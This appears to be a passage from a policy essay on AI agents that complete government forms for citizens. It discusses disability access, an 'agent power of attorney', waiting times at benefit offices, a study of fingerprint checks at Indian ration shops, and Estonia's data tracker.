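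The right matters most to people who cannot use a service without help. Someone with a severe tremor may be able to tell an agent what to write but not fill in 40 boxes. HMRC bans software that imitates a user on its website and exempts only tools that help people sign in, such as saved passwords, so read literally, the ban covers this person's agent. But Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so HMRC might have to allow the agent or offer something that works as well, such as completing the return by phone. In May, HMRC promised clearer rules on automation later in the year. The Americans with Disabilities Act puts a similar duty to accommodate disabled people on US state and local governments.

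Many more people have no recognised disability but still struggle with forms, because they read poorly, are ill or don't know the official language. They depend on relatives and charities, who often use the person's login. Giving an agent a limited mandate could be safer than sharing a login, and the person would not have to show a relative their debts or medical history.

### An agent power of attorney

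A right of access does little for people who have no agent. Jordan, in *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, expects agents to widen the gap between rich and poor if governments ignore or ban them. Wealthier people already pay to avoid queues. Britons can buy a faster passport, and middle-class Brazilians hire "despachantes" to deal with officials for them. Agents whose legal status is unclear are risky and expensive to develop, so their makers will sell them to people who can pay a lot.

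Jordan proposes an "agent power of attorney" to bring such agents into the open. A person could authorise an agent on an approved list to sign for them digitally, but only for certain services. The government would pay the agent's company a fixed fee for each successful application, so the person would not have to pay. The government would also offer its own agent from the start, to prevent private companies from capturing the market. Jordan models the scheme on open banking, where customers let companies on an authorised list manage their accounts.

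The fixed fee would encourage companies to complete more applications, but also to choose easy ones. A claimant with three part-time jobs and missing records may need ten times as much work as a typical applicant. The government would have to pay more for hard cases or require companies to accept everyone. Jordan also thinks the approved list could fail in two ways. If approval is slow, the list will fill up with low-quality agents while rich people use better ones that are not on it. If approval is too easy, criminals will get on the list and gain the power to sign for people.

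A government can also withdraw a public option. The US tax authority launched Direct File, a free filing service, in 2024 after years of resistance from tax-preparation firms, and dropped it before the 2026 filing season.

### People without agents and offices without staff

Fairness is also an argument for restricting agents. Suppose a benefits office has enough staff to decide 2,000 claims a week, and agents raise the number it receives from 2,000 to 2,500. After 12 weeks, 6,000 claims are waiting, and a new claimant waits three weeks longer than before. Claimants without agents wait as long as everyone else, and their applications may be worse than the ones agents prepare.

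Whether this justifies a restriction depends on who sent the extra 500 claims. If they come from people who were always entitled to the benefit but could not manage the form, the office used to stay within its budget because those people went without, and banning agents would bring that back. If the same people keep sending hopeless claims, the office can limit repeated claims for everyone. A temporary cap on agents may be reasonable while the office recruits staff, if urgent cases have a separate route. The office should also help people without agents by phone, or the cap will leave them no better off.

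### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Stricter identity checks can also keep out people who are entitled to help. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied this in Jharkhand, India, in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. Registered households can buy cheap grain at ration shops, but shopkeepers sometimes record false sales and sell the grain elsewhere. The state began requiring a household member to confirm their identity with an Aadhaar fingerprint at each purchase.

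The state introduced the fingerprint machines in random order across 132 sub-districts, 87 in an early group and 45 in a later one, with about 15 million beneficiaries in total. The researchers surveyed households in both groups to measure leakage, the difference between what the government had supplied and what households had received.

On average, the fingerprint check did not reduce leakage, but it reduced the value of food received by roughly 10% for the about 23% of beneficiaries who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

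Leakage fell in a second stage, which began in 2017. The state started to reduce each shop's new deliveries by the amount of grain that should still have been in stock according to electronic records. Many shopkeepers no longer had that grain, so they had less to give their customers. Most of the government's saving came from reduced leakage, but between a fifth and a third came from food that households would otherwise have received. Over the whole reform, corruption fell, but 1.5–2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

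In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors complain that summaries of the study implied there was experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced leakage. They are right that the randomised part showed no such effect. The evidence that leakage fell comes from the second stage, which the state did not introduce at random, so it rests on comparisons over time. The reform's benefit is therefore less certain than the losses to people without a linked number.

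The state meant the second stage to hurt dishonest shopkeepers, but they passed part of the loss on to their customers. An agent's operator could do the same to its clients if an authority penalises it, especially if they cannot switch easily. Given what happened in the first stage, any service that plans to accept only agents with a code and a mandate could first run the new check for several months without refusing anyone, count the people who would have failed, and contact them before the check takes effect.

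### What a list of mandates reveals

Authorities could use Estonia's planned register to check whom an agent acts for, according to Daily Baltic, but the mandates attached to the agent's code could reveal much more. A mandate to book appointments at a psychiatric clinic or handle an asylum application is sensitive even if officials never see what the agent sends. The state could reduce this risk by keeping each mandate with the service that needs it and deleting it some time after it expires.

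Ingham (2026) reports in *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations* that planned reforms, expected to apply in 2027, would let HMRC inspect the software and automated processes behind tax figures. In an ordinary accounting program, these are mostly formulas and settings. An AI agent's figures may also depend on its conversations with the taxpayer, such as one about whether she can claim a holiday as a business trip. Inspectors have good reason to ask why the agent claimed an expense. But if they can read every such conversation, people will stop asking their agents whether something is legal, and their returns may become less accurate.

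### Turning the power on critics

A government can also use its control over access against people who oppose it. Boulos mentions that the US Justice Department can suppress private citizens' speech by asking Apple to remove apps the department dislikes. A government with its own list of approved agents would not need a company's help to shut out an agent.

Suppose a charity runs an agent that helps people appeal against benefit decisions, and half of the appeals succeed. The benefits agency could suspend the agent for excessive use, or take six months to renew its approval. Either would look like routine administration, so the charity would find it hard to prove a political motive.

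ICAEW describes a milder conflict of interest in the British law. HMRC decides whether advisers may keep working, although part of their job is to argue with HMRC. ICAEW says registration systems in other countries are independent of the tax authority. It also criticised a rule in the bill under which HMRC would automatically win a review if its officer missed the deadline. Restoring access instead would give HMRC a reason to finish on time.

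The charity would be safer if an independent body had to approve any suspension longer than a few days. Agencies could also publish how many operators they suspend, why, and for how long, so that outsiders could see whether critics lose access more often than others. A government that controls the body could ignore these safeguards, which is a good reason to keep a paper or telephone route that requires no credential.

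### Estonia's data tracker

Estonia's data tracker, available on the state portal since 2017, lets people see who viewed their data, when and for what purpose. Participation has been voluntary for agencies, and the tracker covers only 22 of more than 300 databases, according to *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026). Liisa Pakosta, the minister for justice and digital affairs, says in *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (Daily Baltic, 2026) that it has helped to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

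On 26 November 2026, the government approved a bill that would make the tracker compulsory for state agencies, but parliament has yet to pass it. Most databases could join within a year, but the final deadline is the end of 2030. An agency that queries a person's data would have to send a record of the query to the tracker, where the person could see it for three years. The Estonian Information System Authority would check that agencies comply and that any exceptions are justified.

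Teige (2026) reports in *When Police Searches Stay Hidden* that authorities could temporarily withhold some records if disclosure might harm criminal proceedings or national security. Pakosta says people would be told after the proceedings end. A short delay is reasonable, since a suspect who saw the query could destroy evidence. But a critic of the government might wait years to learn of an unjustified search, so an independent reviewer has to check long delays.

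If the register of agent codes joined the tracker, the bakery's director could see which agencies had looked up her code, but not whether any of them had blocked her agent, or why. Each agency would report its own queries, so an official could hide a search by not sending the record. Under X-Road, the database's server keeps its own signed log, which the Authority could compare with the tracker to find missing records.

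Estonia has already enforced use of the tracker by cutting off police access to its enforcement register. Authorities use the register to request data from banks and order them to freeze assets. Investigators had access on condition that people could see the queries from 1 October 2026. The tax board and bailiffs connected to the tracker in time, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not. On 22 October the justice ministry asked for their access to be closed, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). They cannot use the register in criminal proceedings until their software is ready.

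The ministry had used the same sanction against the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering. An inspection found that the unit had obtained bank statements through the register without an adequate legal basis, and Pakosta suspended its access in the summer of 2025. Parliament approved rules for restoring it only in October 2026. In Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026), the finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, calls the interruption too long and disproportionate. The suspension protected people's bank data, but it also denied investigators a tool against money laundering for more than a year. A deadline for parliament to act, or temporary access with a judge's approval for each request, would have reduced the disruption to investigations.
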